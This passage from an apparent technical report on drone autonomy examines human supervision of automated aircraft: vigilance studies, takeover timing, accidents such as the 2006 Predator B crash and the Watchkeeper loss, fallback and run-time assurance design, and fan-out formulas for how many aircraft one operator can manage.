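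Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results for professional drone pilots in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. They tested the pilots in the simulator of Wing, a drone delivery company that took part in the research. In hour-long sessions, the pilots supervised dozens of highly automated drones while dealing with approaching crewed aircraft and bad weather. The pilots remained engaged, their situational awareness was good to very good, and their estimated workload generally stayed in the normal range. They looked most at the display of crewed air traffic, followed by Wing's own interface.

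But these watches were short and busy. Each session had six ten-minute periods, three of which contained an unexpected event. In each period, the researchers also asked about workload twice and about the situation three times, so the pilots answered a question every two minutes on average. The pilots knew that an eye tracker was recording where they looked. Their performance shows that pilots can stay engaged for an hour under these conditions, but it is weak evidence of how engaged they would be in the tenth hour of an uneventful shift, which the proposed Part 108 would permit.

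### Does better automation make failures harder to catch?

Critics of automation often argue that as a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor watches less closely and gets less practice, and so misses a larger share of the remaining failures. This can be true even while the total number of missed failures falls. If λ failures occur per hour and the operator fails to catch a share s of them in time, the number missed per hour is λs.

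Suppose a drone has 0.02 problems per hour and its operator misses 10 percent of them, which is 0.002 per hour. If better software halves the problem rate, the number missed rises only if the operator misses more than 20 percent of them. If the software cuts the rate to a tenth, the number missed can't rise, because even an operator who missed every problem would miss only 0.002 per hour. The objection is therefore most serious for small improvements that make a system seem much more dependable than it is.

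Evidence from a simulation of unmanned aircraft partly contradicts the objection. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four aircraft in a two-hour session designed to be undemanding. The students counted symbols on images and checked whether software had correctly picked out enemy tanks. For each image, the software recommended an answer, which the student had to confirm or change within 20 or 30 seconds. The recommendations were right 60 percent of the time for one group and 86.7 percent for the other.

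Accuracy on the harder task, telling the tanks apart, fell over the two hours. It fell more with the less reliable software, the opposite of what the objection predicts. Students also accepted fewer of the software's recommendations on this task as time went on, whereas one theory predicted that tired people would accept more to save effort.

Students in this experiment saw seven to nine images of each kind every 15 minutes, so even the more reliable software made about 17 wrong recommendations in two hours, whereas a drone with 0.005 problems per hour averages one every 200 hours. Students also had to respond to every image, so they could not look away for half an hour. The study is good evidence that unreliable help makes a long watch harder, but it doesn't show whether people will catch a failure they have never seen before.

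Other evidence supports the objection. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues described earlier, busy pilots whose alarm sometimes missed failures caught far fewer of them than pilots with no alarm. The search-and-rescue operators became less likely to intervene after watching robots work alone. The objection seems strongest when an operator has other work and takes silence to mean all is well. More reliable aircraft can still be safer overall, but their operators may catch a smaller share of problems than before.

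Researchers have proposed several ways to keep operators alert:

- **Alerts to regain attention.** Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested alerts given at a varying rate. Participants did one four-hour session with them and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted for much of the time, but may not suit those who can keep their attention on the task.
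- **Something to do after noticing a signal.** Wohleber et al. describe a simulated mission of about 32 minutes in which people became worse at detecting threats. In a follow-up experiment, the decline disappeared when participants could use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected. A civil operator could compare the battery reserve with the plan at each check and enter the difference, which takes more thought than pressing a button marked "OK".
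- **Questions the machine could answer itself.** *I Need Your Help... or Do I?* (2023) proposes "performative autonomy", in which a robot acts as if it were less autonomous than it is to keep its supervisor aware of the situation. The researchers studied this with a simulated Astrobee, a robot that works aboard the International Space Station. For a drone operator, too many unnecessary questions could have the same effect as false alarms.

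These remedies use up some of the time that autonomy was meant to save. A company should first use them on flights where a missed problem would be serious and the aircraft is unlikely to raise an alarm.

### Numbers or words

The experiments with the delivery truck and the grid robot both presented scores in words, which people used to make better decisions. Neither experiment compared words with numbers, so the results don't show which works better.

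The same label can stand for different scores in different studies. In the 2022 grid experiment, a score had to reach 0.75 to count as "very good", while the 2025 aircraft study used that label for anything above 0.5. A score of 0.69 would therefore be "good" in the grid experiment and "very good" in the aircraft study.

A drone operator needs to know when to look next, so the most useful display would probably show that time. It might read "Next check by 14:20" and, underneath, give the figure that time is based on, "about one problem in 200 flight hours on similar flights". A word or colour could help the operator compare several flights at a glance. A company would have to test this design, since none of these experiments displayed a check time.

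The display can also make comparisons that operators would otherwise make from memory. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes older ground stations where operators had to compare health readings with the manufacturer's checklist while flying the mission. These comparisons were prone to error, and the researchers identified them as the main demand on operators' attention. They tried a form with orange and red indicators for two levels of fault. A similar design could show orange when the operator should check sooner than planned and red when they should check immediately.

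### One score or several

In the delivery experiment, people who saw both the outcome and solver scores did best, which is some direct evidence for showing more than one score. When the expected outcome is poor, the solver score also helps the operator decide whether to change the mission or, as in the earlier truck example, give the planner more time.

That evidence covers two scores, but FaMSeC, the framework they come from, has five factors. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* suggests either listing every available factor or summarising them by the worst one. A list takes longer to read, which matters to someone supervising several aircraft. The worst score prevents strong factors from hiding a weak one, but the operator can't tell which factor is weak unless the display names it.

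The scores need a common scale before software can pick the worst. The outcome score runs from −1 to 1, whereas solver quality runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the planner is about as good as the trusted one. If the outcome score is 0.95 and solver quality is 1, the outcome score is lower, even though the forecast is excellent and the planner is only as good as expected. A company could instead set an acceptable minimum for each factor and have the display list any factor that falls below its minimum. The operator would see one line on most flights and could open the full list when something was wrong.

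### Whether to say why confidence fell

An aircraft's estimate of itself is more useful when it includes a reason that helps the operator choose what to do. "Confidence is low" gives little guidance, while "headwind stronger than forecast; battery reserve at risk in 25 minutes" suggests turning back and gives a deadline. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) describes software that can supply much of this information by simulating a task to estimate the chance of success, the most likely point of failure and the time to completion. If a drone is most likely to fail at a river crossing, its operator can plan to be watching when the drone gets there.

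Giving the operator a simple reason for the aircraft's estimate may take little extra computing. The surprise monitor on the ground robot already identified which measurement differed most from its prediction, so a drone's display could show that measurement. The display should state the evidence, such as "altitude 40 metres below prediction", and give a cause only if the software has identified one. People in the grid experiment followed random labels, so a confident but wrong explanation could send an operator to the wrong problem.

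The 2026 expertise study indirectly supports explicit messages. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, and this preference was especially strong among novices. Experienced participants were more willing to step in without a request. This evidence is limited because a stated preference is weaker evidence than improved performance would be, and a request for help is not the same as an explanation.

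According to Israelsen and Ahmed, someone who delegates a task mainly needs to know whether the machine can do it as intended, and following every step of its reasoning would give them back some of the work they had delegated. The interface could therefore keep its explanation short, showing an operator who returns from other work what changed, how long they have and which commands are available, with the technical details one click away.

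## Taking back control and falling back safely

An operator who knows why confidence has fallen still has to correct the problem before the recovery window closes. The worked examples so far have mostly allowed two minutes for this takeover. Researchers have timed parts of a takeover in drone simulators, but seldom a whole one, so a company can't look up the figure for its own operators.

### The steps of a takeover

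Sakakeeny and colleagues break any flight function into four steps: getting information, assessing its impact, planning a solution and carrying it out. An operator who has been studying pipeline images must first notice the call and leave that work. At the end, the command has to reach the aircraft and take effect.

A mistake in an early step leads to mistakes in the later ones. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that is unstable in strong wind at high altitude and has a mountain in front of it. An operator who looks only at the camera picture may climb to clear the mountain and enter stronger wind, whereas one who also reads the altitude and wind speed will descend.

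Rebuilding a picture of the situation is harder from the ground than from a cockpit. The safety researcher Alan Hobbs points out in Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand* that a remote pilot may not know that the aircraft is in turbulence, heavy rain or hail. He also warns that an emergency after a long quiet period can startle the pilot.

For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations. Each described one automated flight in which they had stepped in first and one in which the aircraft had prompted them to. The display was often their only source of current information, and some displays didn't clearly show when a reading was out of date. Several pilots said that hearing an aircraft had helped them, or that not hearing it had slowed them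 down. In three of the nine cases where the pilot stepped in first, the aircraft had a fault it had not yet reported.

The pilots also described acting before they understood. One said that when an automatic speed or height hold does the opposite of what the pilot asked, "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing". In a related mistake, which designers call a mode error, the operator is wrong about which mode the aircraft is in and so expects the wrong behaviour. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface designed to prevent mode errors by showing the same control state everywhere. When the operator takes manual control of a drone, its marker turns yellow on both maps and the text displays read "Manual". An early version also swung the view round to the selected drone, but pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so the designers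 made the movement gentler.

The radio link adds a delay that depends on its route. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 0.24 seconds each way. The operator sees the effect of a command at least 0.48 seconds after sending it, and processing adds more. This delay hardly matters for an order to return home, but it makes hand-flying close to the ground difficult.

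### What researchers have measured

Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*, reviewed 188 publications and included 52, from fields such as drones, crewed flight, healthcare and shipping. The remedies in those 52 covered interfaces, training, the automation itself and how companies organise the work. The review concluded that the literature is still small and that researchers need to understand better how much these remedies help drone operators.

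An older FAA experiment, reported in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012), timed the first step. In it, 32 people, half of them qualified pilots, supervised a simulated unmanned aircraft for about 40 minutes. Each person faced four failures of the engine or the heading control, and only had to press the matching "recovery" button. A quarter of participants failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds when the station was silent, but everyone responded in time when it had engine noise and an audible alarm.

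Sound had a drawback, though. When the heading control failed, the heading drifted by 10 degrees before the warning appeared. Three of the eight pilots at the silent station noticed the drift and responded early, but none of the pilots with sound did. Some participants moved the cursor over the button and waited for the warning.

Participants whose aircraft automatically followed its route responded to engine failures about as well as those who set each heading and altitude themselves. But four failures in 40 minutes are enough to keep anyone alert, so this result is weak evidence against the objection that reliable automation makes failures harder to catch. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, also raised that objection at a National Academies workshop.

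Gundappa and colleagues tested the later steps with 400 people recruited online; no drone experience was required. Each watched ten videos in which a simulated drone got into difficulty and signalled for help. Participants had ten seconds to take in the signal, then up to seven more to choose one of six responses, such as "go down" or "land immediately". One group heard only beeps, another also saw the relevant icons light up, and others also heard a spoken reason such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude."

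| Form of the request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Beeps only | 49% |
| Highlighted icons | 51% |
| Highlighted icons and spoken sentences | 57% |

Participants ran out of time in only about 3 percent of cases, so most failures were wrong decisions. In five of the 20 scenarios, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle ahead. Many participants chose to land, although an icon showed that landing there was impossible. The request had drawn their attention to the fault and the obstacle but not to that icon. Shortening the spoken sentences to fragments did not make participants faster or more accurate.

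The researchers deliberately made the scenarios hard, so professional operators should do better than 57 percent. The comparison between the requests is more useful than the scores. It suggests that an alert should give the reason and flag any option the aircraft has lost.

The largest set of takeover measurements comes from car drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were generally faster in urgent situations and slower when they had been busy with a demanding task. A drone operator would probably take longer, because they have to work out from a screen what a driver can see through the windscreen.

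None of this confirms the two-minute figure. A company can measure its own takeover time by staging alerts in a simulator while operators do their usual other work, and timing each takeover until the aircraft begins the right response. The measured times will be too short if operators expect the drills. The company should plan for a slow takeover, since an average would be too short about half the time. If 59 independent drills all end in the right response, it can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of takeovers under the same conditions would take no longer than the slowest drill. A drill that ends in a wrong command counts as unfinished.

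### A change of control that went wrong

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone with a 66-foot wingspan crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. It had been patrolling the border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. The US National Transportation Safety Board's letter *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains how transferring control of the drone shut down its working engine.

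The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Either console could fly the aircraft, and the same lever had a different function depending on which console was flying. On the console flying the aircraft, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle.

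The pilot's console froze, so he transferred control to the camera console. The checklist required him to set that console's levers to match his own first. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, he was in a hurry and skipped this step. A lever on the camera console was still in the middle position when that console took over, and the engine stopped.

The pilot then saw the aircraft losing altitude but did not know why. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, and the station used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard the alarm but thought it meant a lost satellite connection. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Two years earlier, a US Coast Guard crew had restarted a similar aircraft after the same kind of shutdown.

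The pilot instead commanded the aircraft to fly its lost-link route, the path it follows when it has no contact with the ground. It did so, but without engine power it descended below radio range. Its software could not reopen the fuel valve or restart the engine. To save the battery, it had switched off its satellite link and transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer track it.

The NTSB named the skipped checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the station. Its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, including distinct alarms for critical faults and a readily available backup pilot. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues found hidden errors that the NTSB report had not addressed.

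A checklist is weak protection against mistakes people make when rushed. After the crash, engineers proposed changing the station to block a transfer unless the lever positions matched, which would have prevented this error however rushed the pilot was. The same check would help when an operator takes over from software, because a throttle setting or target altitude left over from an earlier flight can cause similar damage.

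### When the link fails or nobody answers

The lost-link route was a loop of preset points that the aircraft would fly until contact returned. The aircraft could not land without the link, so if contact never returned, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the loop. The NTSB found that the planners had no standard safety-based method for choosing routes and had not done enough to keep the routes away from people and property.

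Pilots also didn't know exactly what the aircraft would do. One pilot set the lost-link altitude at take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. If the link had failed, the aircraft could have descended below its approved airspace. It would also have been less likely to regain contact, because its radio needed a clear line to the ground station.

Modern drones usually have several fallbacks, and the right one depends on what still works.

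| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | Short interruptions, with energy to spare | The wait uses up the energy needed to get home |
| Return by a planned route | The link stays down but the aircraft can navigate | The route may meet a headwind, a storm or high ground |
| Land at a nearby site | The aircraft cannot get home, or a fault is growing | People or vehicles may have moved onto the site |
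| End the flight, for example by cutting power and opening a parachute | The aircraft is out of control or about to enter a forbidden area | The aircraft may be lost and may hit someone |

An unanswered alert can lead to the same sequence. Suppose a drone has 30 minutes of battery left and needs 18 to get home with its reserve intact. It can hover for 12 minutes while it calls the operator, then must leave. If stronger wind lengthens the trip home to 25 minutes, it must leave within 5. The software therefore has to keep recalculating the deadline, and the operator's screen should show it.

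A drone with a failing motor should not hover for 12 minutes, and one that has lost its position cannot follow a route home, so the company should attach a fallback to each kind of failure as well as to each leg of the route. At Nogales, the chosen fallback required a long flight, but the aircraft had no engine power.

Operators need to know these plans in advance. One of the pilots Grindley and colleagues interviewed described still trusting a drone after it lost an engine, because the crew had planned the fail-safe heights and the pilot knew the parachute and airbag would deploy. An operator who didn't know this would have had more reason to interfere.

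### A simple controller in reserve

While lost-link fallbacks deal with the operator's absence, run-time assurance deals with mistakes by the flight software. The main controller flies the aircraft while a separate monitor checks how close the aircraft is to a safety limit. If the aircraft gets too close, the monitor switches control to a backup controller that does something simple, such as stopping, climbing or turning away. Engineers can test the monitor and the backup far more thoroughly than a main controller built on machine learning.

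The monitor has to switch to the backup while it can still succeed. Suppose a multirotor drone is flying towards the edge of its permitted area at 15 metres per second. The backup can slow it by 3 metres per second every second, so stopping takes 15²/(2 × 3), or 37.5 metres. If switching takes half a second, the drone travels another 7.5 metres first. With 5 metres added for position error, the monitor must start switching at least 50 metres from the edge.

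A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so its backup has to turn it. At an airspeed of 25 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the turn radius is about 110 metres. In still air, an aircraft heading straight at the boundary needs that much room, plus the distance it covers while switching and rolling into the turn. With a 7-metre-per-second wind behind it, the 110 metres grows to about 163. If the monitor assumes still air, it will switch too late in a tailwind, even though the backup works as designed.

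Switching very early is safer but makes the main controller less useful, because the backup will keep interrupting flights that would have been fine. The monitor also needs a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. If it takes control 50 metres from the edge and returns it at 51, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. Returning control at 80 metres, and only after the main controller has proposed a path away from the edge, would prevent most of this switching.

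The protection covers only the limits that the monitor checks. A backup that keeps the drone inside its area won't detect that the camera is photographing the wrong pipe, and neither the monitor nor the backup can help if both rely on a false satellite position. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) still lists monitoring during flight and safe fallbacks for AI-run drones among the research that funders should support over the next three to five years. Simple limits such as height and distance are feasible today, but it is harder to define a limit, and a safe response, for the behaviour of several learning systems acting together.

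### How a fallback lengthens the interval

A good fallback lengthens the recovery window, so the operator can wait longer between checks and still catch every problem in time. Suppose a drone's route planner fails three minutes before the drone would reach a mast. If the operator needs two minutes to take over, they have to check every minute. If the drone notices the failure and hovers safely for 20 minutes, they can check every 18 minutes.

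Whether the longer interval is safe depends on how often the fallback works. A fallback that starts correctly in 90 percent of these failures cuts late discoveries by 90 percent. If the other 10 percent still leave the operator only three minutes to act, one who checks every 18 minutes will be too late for about 9 percent of all such failures. A company that can't accept that still needs either a second safeguard or checks every minute.

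A company can achieve this gain without better predicting how often the planner fails, but it needs evidence that the fallback works when the planner does fail. It can collect that evidence by staging failures. Testing a simple fallback many times may therefore be an easier way to justify a longer interval than waiting for enough flight hours to show that a complicated planner rarely fails.

### An intervention that made matters worse

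A fallback can also fail because the operator interrupts it. On 13 June 2018, the British Army lost Watchkeeper WK050, a large surveillance drone, near Aberporth in Wales. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted investigation report in response to a freedom of information request.

According to Forces News's (2019) account of that report, the drone landed beyond its planned touchdown point and its computer failed to register that it was on the ground. Near the end of the runway, the system automatically abandoned the landing and powered up the engine to climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres up. It glided over a road and hit a tree close to a school, 900 metres beyond the intended landing point.

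Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, a user-written entry, also describes a loss of control after a manual override during an automated go-around. The drone was climbing under power until the pilot intervened, so the override turned a go-around into a crash. The go-around might not have ended well anyway, since the computer had already failed to detect one touchdown.

The pilot's decision is understandable, because someone who expects an aircraft to stop and sees it accelerate towards the end of the runway may well think it is out of control. With the aircraft at 12 metres, the pilot probably had only seconds to work out what it was doing. A display reading "automatic go-around: climbing" would have helped, as would a rule, practised beforehand, for when to cut the engine during a go-around. Cutting the engine removes nearly every other option, so pilots should do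 it only when letting the aircraft continue is likely to be worse.

Sometimes neither the operator nor a fallback has time to act. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated the crash of a Tekever AR3 drone at the same airport on 19 March 2025. The drone was on a training flight in good weather, within sight of its crew and no higher than 400 feet. After 19 minutes, it suddenly pitched down, banked sharply and hit the ground inside the airport boundary. The manufacturer concluded that the most probable cause was a failed servo, one of the small motors that move the control surfaces.

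An unpowered fall from 400 feet takes only about five seconds, ignoring air resistance. The crew could already see the aircraft, so closer supervision would hardly have helped. Protection against such a failure has to come from a design feature, such as a second servo, or from keeping people away from the area below.

### Lowering autonomy in flight

The least drastic way to lower a function's autonomy is to start watching it, which moves it from level 4 (manage by exception) to level 3 (supervised automation) on the JARUS scale. The operator gives up some other work but doesn't disturb the aircraft. Grindley and colleagues found that many pilots of larger drones could not fly the aircraft by hand, so for them the innermost control loop has to stay automated.

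If watching isn't enough, a company could train its operators to take the following steps, after testing them in its own simulator.

1. Check what the aircraft is doing now and what it will do next. If it is already carrying out a recovery, let it continue unless that is leading it into danger.
2. If there is no recovery under way, buy time with a fallback that suits the fault, such as hovering. Skip this step if waiting would make the problem worse.
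3. Find the function that is failing. Look at how the readings have changed, and check that they are recent.
4. Lower the autonomy of that function only. If the route planner is at fault, choose the waypoints but leave the stabilising and speed control to the software.
5. Before taking over, match the settings on the receiving controls to those in use. The station should refuse the transfer if they disagree.
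6. Take control, say so aloud if there is a crew, and confirm that the new mode appears on the display.
7. Watch height, speed and power until the aircraft has clearly responded. If something gets worse straight after the change, suspect the change first.

The last step might have saved the Predator B, whose engine stopped at the moment of the transfer. The first step would have made the Watchkeeper's pilot ask whether the climb was deliberate. An operator with only seconds to act can't work through seven steps, so the company has to decide the response in advance and make it a single command.

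### Deciding when to raise it again

An operator who has fixed a problem will want to return to other work, but a few quiet minutes are very weak evidence that the aircraft has recovered. By the rule of three, ten minutes without a problem show only that the true rate is below 18 problems per hour, with 95 percent confidence. The decision to return to other work should therefore depend mainly on whether the operator knows the cause and has removed it.

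If a gust front caused the drop in autonomy and has since passed, the aircraft can run a new self-assessment for the rest of the flight. The operator can restore the earlier level if the result is good, the battery still covers the planned fallback, and the level is within the maximum the company set before take-off. The limit for raising autonomy should be stricter than the one for lowering it. For example, an operator might take over route choices when the wind exceeds 12 metres per second, and hand them back only after it has stayed below 9 for ten minutes.

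The operator should restore one function at a time and watch the aircraft complete a task that would reveal the old fault if it were still there. If a drone misjudged a turn, for example, the operator should watch it make another in similar wind, since ten minutes of straight flight wouldn't test the problem. After that, the first unattended interval should be short, in case problems come in clusters.

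When nobody can explain what happened, the affected function should stay at the lower level until the aircraft lands. It should also stay there after a suspected software fault, since the operator can't repair the software in flight. CHIRP, a British safety-reporting programme, describes a test flight of new software that let a drone track and follow things automatically. The software commanded more thrust than level flight needed, and the drone went out of control and hit two empty parked aircraft, although the pilot had two assistants. After such a fault, the higher level should next be tried over empty ground, once engineers have found the error.

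## Dividing one operator's attention among several aircraft

An operator who can safely leave one aircraft alone for ten minutes can use most of that time to look after others, which is the main commercial reason for wanting longer unattended intervals. Regulators cap how many aircraft one person may oversee, but a company still has to work out how many its operators can manage, which depends on more than the length of the interval.

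### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can effectively control. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain the usual formula with a timeline. The operator works on one vehicle for its interaction time, IT, the average time needed to get it performing acceptably. They then leave it for its neglect time, NT, and fill the gap by working on other vehicles. The gap has room for NT/IT of them. Counting the first vehicle as well,

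fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If the neglect time is 10 minutes and the interaction time is 1 minute, one operator can manage 11 aircraft.

This result holds only if aircraft need help one at a time and the operator goes straight to the right one. Nehme and Cummings point out that neither happens in practice. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so an aircraft may have to queue, and sometimes the operator doesn't notice that it needs help.

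Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the waiting time, WT, to the divisor:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

In the example, one minute of waiting cuts the number of aircraft from 11 to 6.

The formula is exact when the operator sits idle because they haven't noticed a problem, since they lose that working time. It is harsher when an aircraft waits in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. The operator loses no working time in that case, so the waiting time the formula adds is a penalty for letting the aircraft perform badly. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit and don't claim that it predicts exactly how many aircraft a person can control.

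Queues also grow with the number of aircraft, so a company can't measure the wait with four aircraft and assume it will be the same with ten. The table below comes from a standard queueing model, which treats the 10 minutes and the 1 minute as averages of randomly varying (exponentially distributed) times and assumes the operator notices every request immediately.

| Aircraft | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait in the queue |
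|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 38 s |
| 8 | 66% | 65 s |
| 9 | 73% | 83 s |
| 11 | 84% | 129 s |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example could manage eight aircraft. Even eight would be too many if some problems become irreversible within three minutes, because some waits would be much longer than the 65-second average.

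### Waits that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell studied the causes of the waiting using the four-aircraft simulation described earlier, in which some participants had more automated help than others. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, an easier one with seven events that required a change of plan and a harder one with 13.

On average, aircraft waited 35 seconds in a queue, 82 seconds while the participant worked out what to do and gave the command, and 264 seconds because the participant hadn't realised that the aircraft needed anything. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let it fly into a threat area. These unnoticed waits made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

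When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, predicted capacity in the harder sessions fell by 36 percent with the most automated help and by up to 67 percent with the other kinds. Only three people used each kind, so the percentages could easily change in a larger study. The most automated help should have nearly eliminated queues, but predicted capacity still fell, mainly because users failed to notice things.

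A longer neglect time can lead to longer unnoticed waits. Suppose better flight records and a better self-assessment raise the neglect time from 10 minutes to 20. With one minute of waiting, fan-out rises from 6 to 11. If the operator also becomes less vigilant and the average wait grows to three minutes, fan-out returns to 20/4 + 1 = 6. A company that wants the extra aircraft has to keep unnoticed waits short, for example with alerts and a timer for checks.

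### Why the numbers differ so much

Published estimates of how many aircraft one person can supervise range from a handful to a hundred. One of the lower estimates comes from NASA's Langley Research Center. According to Aerospace America, Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology flew five drones at once on simple loops between departures and arrivals at a mock vertiport, with each supervisor monitoring only one. They then had operators supervise several simulated aircraft and comment on the displays. Operators said they would need automation to handle routine work so they could deal with emergencies. They also looked at still images of a display for ten aircraft and said monitoring that many would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the station.

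The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard them present the work, gave a firmer warning that more than four would be problematic. Her warning rests on operators' opinions of a particular display, so it is a reason to be careful with that design but doesn't establish a human limit. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

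*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The finding comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In November 2021, a team took a swarm of drones and ground robots to an army training site built like a town. One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software chose suitable vehicles, planned their routes and sent replacements when batteries ran low.

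The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from signals such as heart rate, breathing and speech. It crossed their overload threshold in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 percent, across eight of the 12 recorded shifts. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The true share of time in overload could be higher, because the researchers couldn't track the commander's eyes inside the headset and instead took visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single large drone.

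The figure of a hundred is a count over a whole shift. On the commander's busiest day, the team added 30 simulated vehicles to its 91 real ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so far fewer were probably active at any moment. Other people acted as safety spotters and changed the batteries. Both commanders had helped to develop the system.

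Xu and colleagues tested fleet size more directly when they evaluated FleetScape, the interface that marks manually controlled drones in yellow. Six experienced pilots each supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused the simulation to ask the pilots what the drones were doing and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
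|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (10 is highest) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row is the average per drone multiplied by the number of drones. Total output was highest with 15 drones, but pilots lost a lot of awareness between 5 and 10, which matters for avoiding collisions. With 15 drones, pilots mostly stopped improving the plan and dealt with problems as they came up. One pilot said that five would be comfortable but "15 I only do in a simulator".

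Much of the gap between four and a hundred comes from what each study counts. The OFFSET commander could send a group of vehicles with one order, so the interaction time was shared among the group. Workload rose sharply when the commander couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. One commander described feeling "red lined". By the fan-out formula, an operator who can manage 11 aircraft individually could manage 11 groups of ten, as long as no problem affects only one member of a group.

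The number of aircraft one operator can manage also depends on the consequences of failure. OFFSET's drones cost about $750 to $3,900 each and flew over a closed site, so the team could lose several and still call the mission a success. A company flying over houses can't use that standard. It should count only the aircraft an operator can supervise while keeping late discoveries of problems within the company's limit, which will be a smaller number.

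### Work that autonomy does not remove

Some demands on the operator have little to do with how competent the aircraft is. A NASA-backed working group led by Aptima, which met in July 2025, has been studying how many people a fleet needs. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)* reports research suggesting that communication matters more than the number of aircraft. Samantha Emerson, the principal investigator, told Urban Air Mobility News that the ideal ratio is "more complex than simply the number" of aircraft.

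Suppose air traffic controllers call an operator about each aircraft every five minutes, and each call takes 20 seconds. With ten aircraft, the calls would take up two thirds of the operator's time even if none of the aircraft had a problem. Better self-assessment wouldn't reduce that time, but software that answered routine calls would.

Air-taxi developers face this problem early because their aircraft share routes with airliners. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft on instrument routes around San Francisco Bay. The simulation measured the supervisor's workload, awareness and response time to communications, as well as how long tasks were delayed. These measurements are more useful for deciding how many aircraft to assign to each supervisor than asking whether the supervisor felt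 able to cope.

Even short interruptions make the operator's job harder, because the operator has to remember what each aircraft was doing. The OFFSET commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, especially when a colleague switched quickly between asking for information and giving new tasks. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of interruptions. Participants watch recordings of several aircraft, a memory task interrupts them, and the researchers test what they know about the situation.

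### Choosing which aircraft to check next

An operator supervising several aircraft must decide in what order to check them as well as how often. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, propose measuring how often operators choose the robot they would choose under the best possible strategy. They concede that this strategy may be impossible to know, but it can be approximated.

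A reasonable approximation for aircraft needs only numbers from the earlier interval rules. An aircraft is due for a check when the time since its last one reaches its margin, which is the recovery window minus the takeover time. Waiting until then causes no late discoveries, but at λ problems per hour, each further minute of delay adds λ/60 late discoveries on average.

Under a simple rule, the operator checks the aircraft with the earliest due time unless two or more are overdue. In that case, they check the overdue aircraft with the highest problem rate. If some failures would do more harm than others, they multiply each aircraft's problem rate by the likely harm before comparing.

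In the invented example below, each check takes one minute.

| Aircraft | Problems per hour | Margin | Last check | Due | Late discoveries per minute overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over farmland | 0.005 | 30 min | 25 min ago | In 5 min | 1 in 12,000 |
| B, in hills | 0.08 | 10 min | 4 min ago | In 6 min | 1 in 750 |
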